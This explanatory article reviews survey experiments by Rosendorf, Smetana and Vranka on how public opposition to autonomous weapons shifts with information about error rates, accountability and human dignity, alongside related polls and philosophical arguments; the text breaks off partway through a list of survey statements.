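# How far public attitudes to killer robots can shift: the experiments of Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka

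## Public opposition to autonomous weapons and the question the three researchers asked

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), while campaigners call them "killer robots". States have debated limits on them since 2013 in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Public opinion is part of that debate because most people tell pollsters they oppose the weapons. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, three researchers linked to the Peace Research Center Prague, study how firm that opposition is. In their survey experiments, they randomly split respondents into groups, give each group a slightly different version of the same story, and compare the answers.

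### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon differs from an ordinary armed drone in that it chooses its own target. An ordinary drone may navigate, land or refuel on its own, but a person still decides what to hit. In their main experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave respondents a short description of each. The remote-controlled drone has "a human pilot who decides which target to hit with the missile". The autonomous drone has "a computer program that, once activated, decides which target to hit", and no person steps in after that. The descriptions differ only in who or what decides, which suits an experiment, but they do not explain how the program recognises a target or how narrowly its makers have limited what it may attack.

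The three researchers give the Harpy as a possible example of autonomy. It is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying bomb that stays over an area until it detects enemy radar signals, then dives at their source. Once it has found a match, the people who launched it can no longer call it off. The Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon by the definition above, but because it looks for radar sets, it does not have to distinguish combatants from civilians. That is the problem most people probably have in mind when a pollster mentions machines that choose whom to kill.

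Official definitions are changing too. In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a definition that covers the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in a strike.

### The Martens Clause and the public conscience

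Public opinion matters to the legal argument against autonomous weapons because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899. Where no specific rule applies, the clause protects people under general principles, including those based on the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, used the clause in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. It argued that many people find the idea of machines deciding to kill shocking, and that states should take this into account whatever the military benefits. In a later report, it cited several opinion surveys in which majorities opposed the weapons, though it considered open letters from experts a better guide to public conscience.

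How much this helps the campaigners depends on how the Martens clause is interpreted. Rob Sparrow, a philosopher who has argued against autonomous weapons, described three readings on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Powerful states tend to prefer a narrow reading, in which the clause only confirms that customary law still binds them. Human rights organisations often prefer a broad reading, in which public conscience is itself a source of law and can forbid a practice that no treaty mentions. In a moderate reading, public conscience helps to interpret existing treaties but cannot create a prohibition. Arguing for a ban on the basis of the clause requires the broad reading.

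A poll may be the wrong way to measure the public conscience. Sparrow points out that the relevant public is the whole world, that answers change with the wording of the question, that few people know much about weapons that are still mostly hypothetical, and that opinion can swing quickly. He would look for the public conscience in the conclusions of a wide and open debate, where people have to give each other reasons, rather than in a sum of individual answers. An experiment can test whether opinion does swing quickly.

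### What the polls found

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, produced one of the early surveys. The polling firm YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans in May 2013. According to *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), YouGov first told respondents that people piloted existing drones remotely, but that several nations were developing weapons able to make targeting and firing decisions alone. It then asked how they felt about "the trend toward using completely autonomous robotic weapons in war". About 55% were opposed, including 39% of the whole sample who were strongly opposed. Half the respondents saw the words "lethal robots" instead of "robotic weapons", which made almost no difference to the answers. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?*, Carpenter concluded that campaigners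 were channelling an existing fear and had not created it with a frightening name.

The international figures come mostly from the polling company Ipsos, which worked for the campaign. In December 2018 Ipsos surveyed 18,795 adults online in 26 countries. Its question described weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", contrasted them with current drones, and asked how people felt about their use in war. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (Ipsos, 2019) reported that 61% were opposed overall and 22% in favour. In Turkey 78% were opposed and in the United States 52%, while Israelis split evenly and half of Indians were in favour. Ipsos warned that in ten countries, including India, China and Turkey, its samples represented a richer and better connected part of the population.

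Ipsos had found 56% opposed in 23 countries in January 2017, and Human Rights Watch took the rise since then as a sign that public sentiment was hardening. The rise may partly reflect that, but Ipsos had also added three countries and slightly revised the question. Opposition in China went up by 24 percentage points in under two years, and it is hard to believe that so many people reconsidered a weapon they had barely heard of. A third round, in December 2020, found nearly the same total opposition as the second, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021).

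Opposition has continued as AI has become part of everyday life. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) commissioned a poll of 2,200 US adults, conducted in March 2026. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57% disagreed that AI weapons should "ever" have permission to decide on their own to take a life in war.

| Poll | Where | Opposed | In favour or not opposed | Not sure |
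|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, May 2013 | United States | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| Ipsos, January 2017, from Human Rights Watch | 23 countries | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Ipsos, December 2018 | 26 countries | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| Ipsos, December 2020, from Human Rights Watch | 28 countries | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| ARI, March 2026 | United States | 57% | 29% | 14% |

A broader survey suggests that the objection is fairly specific to fully autonomous lethal force. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which varied in whether they involved killing and in how much the machine did alone. People in every country were least accepting of fully autonomous lethal force.

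The reasons people give for opposing autonomous weapons vary more between surveys than the share who oppose them. In its 2018 poll, Ipsos let opponents tick several concerns from a list. 66% chose the statement that machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45% that they would suffer technical failures. Carpenter had let people write their own explanations, and opponents most often wrote that machines cannot match human judgement of a situation, which is at least partly a complaint about performance. So the same opposition looks like a moral principle or like doubt about the technology, depending on how researchers ask for the reasons.

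### The complaint about questions without context

Rosendorf and colleagues accept that the polls point to a strong public aversion, but they object that pollsters often ask about autonomous weapons without any context, so the answers may reflect a general pacifism. Someone who opposes all air strikes, for example, will tell Ipsos that she strongly opposes autonomous weapons, but she would have said the same about bombers. Carpenter and Ipsos both mentioned ordinary drones in their questions, but this does not solve the problem, because neither asked respondents to rate ordinary drones as well.

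In the 2023 experiment, respondents choose whether a commander should carry out a strike with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Dislike of air strikes counts equally against both options, so a preference for one should come from the difference between a human pilot and a program. However, the choice doesn't show whether respondents want autonomous drones to exist, since someone could prefer one for this strike and still sign a petition to ban them.

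Carpenter thinks that adding context makes matters worse. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), an essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she replied to the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had found that opposition weakens when the weapons offer a military advantage. She argued that a scenario steers people towards the answer its author has in mind, and that the best measure of opinion is what people say when nobody has primed them. In her view, researchers who want to learn about context should ask respondents to explain their answers. This is a good objection to reporting the answer to a loaded scenario as what the public thinks. It has less force against an experiment meant to find out what would change people's minds, because such an experiment studies the steering itself. Carpenter's own data also give a reason to run one. In 2013, the Americans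 who supported autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect US troops, and hardly any of them mentioned sparing civilians. The possibility that a machine might make fewer mistakes about civilians had not shaped opinion much, because few people had considered it.

### Algorithm aversion

The 2023 study takes its title from psychology. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Beforehand, some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would count in ten rounds that paid a dollar for each close prediction.

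The model outperformed the humans in all five studies. But people who had watched it work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues think this is because people forgive a human error more easily than the same error from a machine. For example, a driver might shrug off picking a slow route himself but stop trusting a GPS that picked it.

This does not apply directly to weapons, because the participants lost confidence after seeing the model err, and hardly anyone who answers a survey has seen an autonomous weapon do anything. A second problem is that algorithm aversion, strictly defined, means preferring the human even when the algorithm performs as well or better. Someone who picks the human pilot because she expects the program to hit more civilians may not be averse to algorithms at all, whether or not her expectation is right. If a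 survey leaves out the error rates, its results can't separate these two reasons for choosing the human. The reluctance it measures to choose the autonomous weapon, called the "baseline aversion", can therefore be a mixture of algorithm aversion and beliefs about accuracy.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people also rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and trust them more when researchers make the same task seem more objective. Identifying an insurgent in a village can seem like a judgement call when people imagine a soldier doing it, but more like a measurement when they are given an error rate.

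Recent reviews support a more modest version of the general claim. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies with some 82,000 participants. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations on average, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for attention to the individual case. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of the first case and therapy as an example of the second. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, reviewed two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, 0.21 standard deviations, which had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

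There is not enough evidence to conclude that aversion to autonomous weapons is fading too. Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted most negatively to robots, and unusually negatively in areas such as public safety, though Qin and colleagues found the reverse about robots, so that question is open. In January 2026, well after consumers had got used to chatbots, Jungherr and colleagues still found autonomous killing at the bottom of the list. The reviews do suggest that people who come to believe autonomous weapons are more capable should become more willing to use them, unless they think a decision to kill requires a human to consider the particular person.

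### Elasticity, two kinds of concern, and odds ratios

Rosendorf and colleagues use "elasticity" loosely, without an economist's formula, to mean how much stated support changes when respondents are given different information. High elasticity does not by itself explain the baseline aversion, because a fact may change people's support strongly even if its absence was never their main reason for objecting.

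How long opposition will last depends partly on people's reasons for it, and the researchers borrow a distinction between contingent and non-contingent concerns. Better technology could remove a contingent concern. The standard example is target misidentification, in which a weapon wrongly identifies civilians as legitimate targets. A non-contingent concern, such as the belief that it is wrong for a machine to kill a person, would remain even if the weapon were perfectly accurate. Concerns about responsibility can be of either kind. Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly answer for what the weapon did. A legal rule could settle this concern for people who only want someone to pay for the damage, but a rule that names a commander would not help those who think it unjust to punish him for something he could neither foresee nor control.

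The researchers report many of their results as odds ratios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people out of 100 in one group choose the autonomous drone and 80 choose the remote-controlled one. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are 20 to 80, or 0.25. In another group of 100, 50 choose each, so the odds are 1. The odds ratio between the groups is 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. An odds ratio of 4 does not mean that four times as many people chose the autonomous drone, since the share who chose it was only two and a half times as large, at 50% compared with 20%.

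### The researchers and their three studies

Smetana heads the Peace Research Center Prague, where Vranka is a researcher, and both teach at Charles University. Rosendorf received his doctorate from Charles University in 2024 and works at both the Prague center and IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, according to the institute's page about him, *Dr. Ondřej Rosendorf*. The three have run similar experiments on attitudes to nuclear and chemical weapons.

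Their work on autonomous weapons began with *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments* (2022), a short article in the journal *Peace and Conflict*. *Algorithmic Aversion?* followed in *Security Studies*, online in September 2023 and in an issue in 2024. It tests how Americans respond to three concerns: that the machine makes more mistakes, that nobody will be held responsible for them, and that death by algorithm violates human dignity. For *Mind over Metal* (2026), in *International Studies Quarterly*, Anja Dahlmann joined them to run the experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, they wanted to know whether people elsewhere respond to the risk of error as Americans do, and whether it matters if the enemy is a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

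## Error: how support changes when the machine misidentifies fewer civilians

The main experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* tests how the aversion changes when people learn how often each weapon picks the wrong target. From 7 to 9 June 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues surveyed 999 adult US citizens through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. Prolific tends to attract younger, more liberal and better educated people, and more men, so the researchers set quotas for gender and party. The sample still didn't fully match the US population. For example, 63% had a university degree, compared with 48% in the census figures.

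### The scenario and the five groups

Everyone read the same story in three parts. In the first, their country had joined a UN-mandated multinational force to end the insurgency of the jihadist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the second, the force had received intelligence about a suspected training camp in a nearby village, and the commander was deciding whether to attack it with a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. The third part explained the difference between the drones and said that a strike from afar would keep UN troops out of danger, but that the drone might misidentify civilians as targets and kill them.

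The researchers then varied what people read about that risk. The control group read nothing more, while the other groups read how often each drone had supposedly misidentified civilians as insurgents in previous operations. The two drones had the same error rate in the "equal risk" group, but the remote-controlled drone's rate was modestly higher in the "unequal risk" group and substantially higher in the "highly unequal risk" group. A fifth group read the equal rates and a statement that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. The statement made no significant difference to what people chose.

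The researchers kept the percentages low because people might see a strike with a high chance of killing civilians as indiscriminate, whichever drone carried it out. They drew partly on data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes is a civilian. That figure is only a rough guide to misidentification, since a drone can hit its intended target and still kill a bystander.

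Finally, respondents said which drone they wanted the commander to use. Those who answered "neither" then had to pick one of the two, and the main analysis uses that forced choice. Respondents also explained their choice in their own words and answered a "manipulation check", a question testing whether they had taken in the percentages they had just read.

No group read that the autonomous drone makes more mistakes, so the experiment can only show how far support rises with good news about the machine. Support in the control group was so low, however, that bad news could hardly have reduced it much.

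### What people chose

Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. In the equal-risk group, the odds of choosing it were about twice as high (odds ratio 2.011, p = 0.034). The p-value means that if the information had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3 times in 100. The odds in the unequal-risk group were about ten times those in the equal-risk group (odds ratio 10.24, p < 0.001). Making the pilot's record much worse, instead of modestly worse, raised the odds only slightly (odds ratio 1.241, p = 0.308).

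These ratios are easier to grasp as percentages. If 7% chose the autonomous drone, the odds were 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Multiplying by 2.011 gives odds of 0.151 in the equal-risk group, or a share of about 13% (0.151 / 1.151). The same steps give about 61% for the unequal-risk group and 66% for the highly unequal one.

This calculation starts from a rounded 7%, so its results are slightly off. The group sizes allow a more accurate one. The control group had 216 people, so 7% must mean 15 or 16 of them, and only 16 is consistent with the other results. The counts in the table below are reconstructed, but they reproduce all three odds ratios and their p-values, so they can't be far wrong.

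| Group | What respondents read about misidentification | Chose the autonomous drone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No figures | 16 of 216 (7%) |
| Equal risk | Same risk for both drones | 28 of 202 (14%) |
| Unequal risk | Modestly higher risk for the remote-controlled drone | 117 of 188 (62%) |
| Highly unequal risk | Substantially higher risk for the remote-controlled drone | 137 of 204 (67%) |

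A modest advantage in accuracy was enough to produce a majority for the autonomous drone. With 188 people in the group, sampling error puts the share between about 55% and 69%, so the majority is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that a larger advantage adds nothing. Support is 5 percentage points higher in the last group than in the one before, but with groups this small the true difference could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 14. The forced choice also hides some of the effect, because someone already persuaded by the modest advantage would give the same answer with a larger one, even if it made her much more comfortable with the autonomous drone.

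According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"! Read our new article!*, attitudes "swiftly lean towards favoring" the weapons when people read about a lower risk. Each person in the experiment chose only once, so the shift is a difference between groups rather than a change in anyone's mind. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is good evidence that the information made the difference. It doesn't show how people who have already taken a position against autonomous weapons would respond to hearing that they are accurate, and those people might be much harder to persuade.

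### Believing the machine errs more, and preferring the human anyway

The control group's 7% doesn't separate algorithm aversion in the strict sense from a belief that the machine makes more mistakes. Many Americans do hold the belief. The researchers gave the control group's scenario to another 300 people on Prolific and asked them to estimate the risk of misidentification for each drone before choosing between them. On average they guessed about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. People who thought the autonomous drone was the less risky of the two were more likely to choose it. (The researchers' definition of the risk difference would imply the opposite, but their explanation of the result makes clear what they meant.)

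The odds ratio for this relationship was 1.036, probably for each percentage point of perceived risk. If so, closing the average gap of 18 points would multiply the odds of choosing the autonomous drone by about 1.9 (1.036 to the 18th power). That is close to the ratio of 2.011 in the main experiment, where the researchers closed the gap by telling people that the risks were equal. The agreement may be partly luck, and the survey shows only a correlation, but both results suggest that the belief has a real and rather small effect on the choice between the drones.

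The change in support is small because doubling very low odds still leaves them low. In the equal-risk group, 174 of 202 people, or 86%, chose the human pilot after reading that he was no more accurate than the program. Telling people the risks were equal removed very little of the baseline aversion, but it should have removed most of it if the aversion were mainly a belief that machines make more mistakes.

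The written explanations seem to support the opposite conclusion. Most people in the control group who chose the remote-controlled drone mentioned the risk of error. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." Rosendorf and colleagues take such answers and the risk estimates as a sign that beliefs about accidents could be one of the main causes of the baseline aversion, but they say their experiment doesn't establish this.

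Disbelief in the figures can't fully explain the equal-risk group's answers. Some people in that group no doubt thought that AI can't tell a farmer from an insurgent, and kept that view despite a sentence about previous operations. But similar figures from the same supposed source had a huge effect when they showed the machine making fewer errors. People who dismissed the figures as made up should have dismissed them in both cases.

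A better explanation is that many people prefer the human pilot, but only weakly. A forced choice records which option someone prefers, not how strongly. When the two drones are equally accurate, even slight discomfort with the machine is enough to make someone choose the pilot, and a large majority do. When the pilot endangers more civilians, many people decide that the added risk outweighs their discomfort. The gap between 14% and 62% suggests that about half of the respondents fell into this group. Their written answers are consistent with this explanation, since people who mildly prefer a human will often give accuracy as the reason, and may sincerely believe it.

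Many respondents still chose the pilot even though he would misidentify more civilians in the scenario. They made up 38% of the unequal-risk group and 33% of the highly unequal one. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, and here it would lead to more innocent deaths.

It's hard to know what these people have in common. Some probably object to machines that decide to kill, however well they perform. Others may have distrusted the figures, or skimmed them, and could change their minds after years of reliable use. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, likewise argue that the stability of attitudes to autonomous weapons depends on moral conviction and on whether people care about the weapons' inherent characteristics or their outcomes.

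Another of the researchers' surveys suggests that the baseline aversion has several sources. It asked 1,037 people to compare the two drones on a list of qualities. One part of the analysis used about 160 people who had read no risk figures and made their comparisons before choosing a drone. They were more likely to choose the autonomous drone if they thought it less likely to misidentify civilians, if they thought it more likely to accomplish the mission, or if they thought killing by a computer program more ethical than killing by a human. This again is only a correlation in a small group, and people who already like a weapon may rate it more highly on every quality. Still, beliefs about error predicted people's choices even when the researchers controlled for the other qualities.

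### How far the result can be trusted

Of the two main comparisons, the one between the control and equal-risk groups is less solid, and it gives only weak evidence that equal figures increase support at all. In the equal-risk group, 28 people chose the machine, against 16 in the control group. If just two of those 28 had chosen the pilot, the p-value would have risen to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result also disappears when the researchers weight the sample to resemble the US population, and when they exclude people who failed the manipulation check. They had a good reason to keep those people in the main analysis, since dropping respondents after random assignment can leave groups that are no longer comparable.

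The small rise in support in the equal-risk group is also hard to interpret. People who see no figures guess very high risks for both drones. The researchers chose conservative figures, so the equal-risk group probably read that both drones were safer than they would have assumed. Support may have risen because the two drones were equally risky, or because the whole strike seemed less dangerous.

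The jump between the equal-risk and unequal-risk groups held up in the researchers' robustness checks, and it is so large that moving a few respondents from one column to the other would make no difference. It is unclear how far it applies outside the survey.

The most important limitation is that the researchers stipulated the risks. Respondents read a figure from previous operations, and nobody in the story disputed it. In a real war, the figure would probably come from the military that wanted to use the weapon, and human rights groups would challenge how it had counted civilians. Accuracy would also vary with the terrain, the enemy and the weather. The experiment shows what people choose when they have a clear and credible comparison, which the public may never get.

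The forced choice also means that the 62% who picked the autonomous drone did not necessarily approve of autonomous weapons. Some may have wanted no strike at all and picked the drone as the lesser evil because they could not answer "neither".

The researchers discuss a possible bias in their questionnaire. Before making their choice, respondents said how much they approved of drone strikes abroad, which might have made the remote-controlled drone look like the respectable answer. The researchers reply that the question didn't specify the type of drone, and that people are less inclined to give respectable answers online than to an interviewer. Every group answered the question, so while it might have lowered support for the autonomous drone in all of them, including the 7% figure, it is unlikely to have created the large differences between groups.

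The results may also depend on the scenario. Boko Haram is a very unsympathetic enemy, the UN has approved the operation, and neither drone puts a soldier at risk. Americans might think differently about a war with another state, and people in other countries might think differently even about this scenario.

### The same question in four countries

In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues addressed both of these last doubts with a four-country experiment in which the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They preregistered the study, putting their plans on record in advance, so they had less freedom to look for a striking result afterwards.

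The Peace Research Center Prague reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk. This makes it much harder to dismiss the 2022 result as peculiar to Americans or a fluke of one Prolific sample. The four countries differ greatly in their politics and recent experience of war, and one might have expected Germans, for example, to be less willing to let a machine decide in return for a lower error rate.

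The identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Most earlier experiments were American and many used terrorist targets, so it was reasonable to suspect that they had inflated support by giving people an enemy who was easy to hate. The new result counts against that suspicion, although the study could have missed a small effect. Because both terrorists and an aggressive state are villains, the comparison can't show how people would judge the same strike in a war they doubted was just, or in one their own country had started.

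Respondents in China were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries, but this finding needs more caution than the one about risk. The effect of the risk information comes from comparing randomly assigned groups within each country, so it doesn't matter much if, say, the Chinese sample is more urban than the German one. Comparing overall support between countries is less reliable because the results also depend on who joins each survey panel, how the questions translate, and how freely people feel they can answer questions about the military.

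Support is higher in China, but people there aren't necessarily comfortable with the weapons. Chinese respondents may well be more favourable than Germans to military AI in general, but Jungherr and colleagues found that fully autonomous killing was its least popular use in nine countries, including China.

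## Responsibility and human dignity: the concerns that moved support less

The three researchers' evidence on responsibility and human dignity comes from their earlier surveys of Americans. Neither concern affected support nearly as much as error did, but the researchers tested both less directly.

### The responsibility gap

We don't usually blame people for things they couldn't control. If a wheel comes off a well-maintained car without warning, the driver is not at fault for the crash. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, credit the philosopher Andreas Matthias with applying this principle to machines that learn. Such a machine's behaviour changes after it is built, so its makers and users may be unable to predict the harm it does. It also makes little sense to blame the machine itself.

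Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this into an argument against using autonomous weapons at all:

1. A country can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly answer for the people it kills.
2. It is unfair to make people answer for what they could neither control nor foresee.
3. Once a weapon is autonomous enough, neither its programmers nor its commander can control or foresee what it will attack.
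4. The weapon can't answer for its actions either, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

His example is an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. There is a reason for its decision, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but it doesn't justify the killing. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

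Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Sparrow agrees that negligent programmers are to blame, but programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and a weapon that learns may do things that nobody programmed. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander is a more natural candidate for blame. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for the shells that land off target, because he accepted that risk. Sparrow thinks the same is true of existing autonomous weapons, but would not be true of a machine that really chose its own targets. The officer would then be more like someone who sends child soldiers into battle. He doesn't fully control them, because they make their own decisions, but they are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

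The usual reply is that people make many decisions before the machine makes its own. According to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt holds that programmers and commanders would be accountable for atrocities if they disregarded the law of war when programming or deploying the weapon. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, adds that armies already divide responsibility this way. Human soldiers make their own decisions within limits set by their superiors, who answer for harm they failed to take the necessary steps to prevent.

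This reply narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A commander who sends a badly tested weapon into a crowded town has done something wrong, even though he didn't pick the target. But if everyone took proper precautions and the aircraft still bombed the surrendering soldiers, nobody could be blamed under command responsibility. Sparrow accepts that accidents like this happen in every war. He objects to weapons for which they would be typical, so his objection depends largely on how often an autonomous weapon would surprise careful people.

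Some philosophers reject the first premise instead, and it does look too strong. If an autonomous weapon spared many civilians whom human pilots would have killed, it would be odd to forbid the weapon because nobody could be punished for the deaths it still caused.

### Whom people blame after a strike

Surveys about responsibility can easily mix up three things: whom people blame after a strike, whether they think blame is harder to assign when a machine chose the target, and whether that difficulty makes them less willing to use the machine. Someone could blame the commander, struggle to say how much of the blame he deserves, and still want him to use the autonomous drone.

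For their 2022 article, Rosendorf and colleagues described to US citizens a military strike that killed civilians, varying how autonomous the weapon was. As autonomy increased, people approved of the strike less and thought it less ethical, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much. The researchers concluded that the public still holds humans morally responsible.

This doesn't refute Sparrow, because his argument is about who deserves blame. If he is right, a public that blames the commander is treating the commander unfairly. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for a terrible outcome but nobody deserves the punishment. As Kneer and Christen explain, Danaher worries that people will pick a scapegoat, or that manufacturers and armies will encourage them to blame the robot.

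Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, got a different result about blame. In three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public, they varied how autonomous the machine was. The more autonomous it was, the less people blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians.

People may shift some blame to the commander when an AI commits a war crime. Kneer and Christen gave a version of Sparrow's example to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half the versions and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other half. On a seven-point scale, people held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but they held the general more responsible when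 he had sent the AI. The average for pilot and general together hardly changed. People in the US and Germany rated the AI's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, although Sparrow had thought most of us would find it absurd to hold a machine responsible.

If something similar happened in the American studies, blame would shift from operators to commanders. Zwald and colleagues would then find that operators were blamed less, while a measure that combined the two roles could stay level. This explanation fails if blame for operators alone also stayed constant in the 2022 study.

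The kind of harm could also matter. Commanders often expect some collateral damage when they approve a strike, so those deaths are partly their decision whatever weapon they use. It is harder to blame a person for a mistake about a target when a program has taken over the drone operator's job. People still blame humans for the harm autonomous weapons do, but it seems more likely than not that they blame operators less. Zwald and colleagues found this decline in a representative sample, whereas Rosendorf and colleagues only failed to find a difference.

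An earlier pair of experiments mostly measured something else, though the results seem to make the conflict worse. In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) surveyed 239 soldiers and civilian staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, and 294 civilians from the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Everyone read about a drone protecting a convoy near Mosul, Iraq, that destroyed a car carrying four apparently armed people and killed five children playing near the road. In one version, a human operated the drone. In the other two it was autonomous, and one of these added that the drone weighed the pros and cons before deciding to attack.

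The ministry's staff assigned more blame in the human-operated version, and the online civilians assigned more in the autonomous ones. However, the researchers asked only how far people agreed that "the drone is to blame for the action", and did not ask them to rate the operator or the commander. The question is also ambiguous when a human operates the drone, because one person may count the pilot as part of "the drone" while another takes the words literally and finds it silly to blame a machine. This ambiguity alone could produce opposite results in two groups.

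Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, the master's thesis behind the ministry study, reports 32 more people in one of the autonomous groups than in the human-operated group. She suggests that some people had expected a survey about autonomous weapons and left when they read about a human pilot, though faulty software could also be the cause. If people did leave, the groups may not be comparable. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, also criticise the 101-point answer scale as finer than people's real opinions. They point out that civilians die in every version, so the study can't show how people respond to a weapon that spares them.

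### Telling people that officers will answer for civilian deaths

In the main experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the fifth group read that officers had a duty to minimise the risk and would answer for any unlawful deaths. This group was not significantly more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who had read only the equal figures (odds ratio 1.219, p = 0.484).

The group had 189 members, and the odds ratio implies that 31 of them, or 16%, chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14% without the statement. With groups of this size, the true effect could range from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 10. The statement may have helped a little, but far less than greater accuracy, which raised support by 48 points. The researchers repeated the comparison with a larger sample in their survey of 1,037 people and again found no significant effect.

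The larger survey suggests that most people did not take it for granted that someone would be held accountable whichever drone the commander used. In it, 57% said that legal accountability for civilian deaths would be harder to assign with an autonomous drone than with a remote-controlled one, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. Reading the statement had no significant effect on how hard people thought it would be to assign responsibility.

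This makes the null result hard to interpret. Unchanged support would show that the worry doesn't matter if the researchers had removed it, but they don't seem to have done so. Their statement covers the strike as a whole, so it reassures people equally about both drones and gives them little reason to switch from one to the other. It also can't satisfy people who share Sparrow's objection, since they think it unfair to punish an officer for what the machine chose to do.

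The larger survey provides better evidence. People who thought responsibility would be harder to assign for the autonomous drone were not significantly less likely to choose it (the odds ratios were 0.991 for legal accountability and 0.979 for moral responsibility). The written explanations in the main experiment are consistent with this. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice, whereas over half of the opponents in the Ipsos poll had ticked the statement that the weapons would be unaccountable. People seem to recognise the concern when a pollster mentions it, but few think of it themselves.

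Participants may still care about responsibility. They were choosing a drone for a single strike, before anyone had died. They might care a great deal about responsibility after a strike had killed children and the army refused to name an officer, or when deciding whether to support a treaty. The researchers also never told participants that nobody would be held accountable. Doing so would test Sparrow's worry more directly, ideally in a scenario where the autonomous drone is more accurate, because when the drones are equally accurate, support for the autonomous one is already so low that it could hardly fall further.

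### The dignity argument

The argument from dignity is about how a person dies, so it would apply even to a weapon that never hit a civilian. Its supporters say that an algorithm treats people as data points, which violates their right to be treated as more than objects. A machine does not understand what it means to take a life, and nobody can appeal to its humanity, whereas a soldier might look at the person in front of him and decide not to shoot.

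Critics reply that it may make no difference to the victim whether a human or a machine kills him, and that any indignity matters less than killing fewer civilians by mistake. They add that human soldiers often fail to meet the argument's standard. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later article by Sparrow, argues that using autonomous weapons is morally no different from using accepted ones in terms of respect for the enemy. An artillery shell doesn't understand death either, and the gunner may be miles away from people he never sees. A defender can answer that the gunner at least decided to fire at that place. This is a real difference, but it's hard to see why such a remote decision would do much for the dignity of the people under the shell.

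The researchers did not vary dignity in the experiment, because they regard it as a non-contingent concern that comes with the weapon whatever the circumstances. They measured how much each person cared about it instead. A month after the main experiment, they surveyed the same people again, and 836 of the 999 took part. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a six-point scale:

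- Even terrorists should be treated with dignity.
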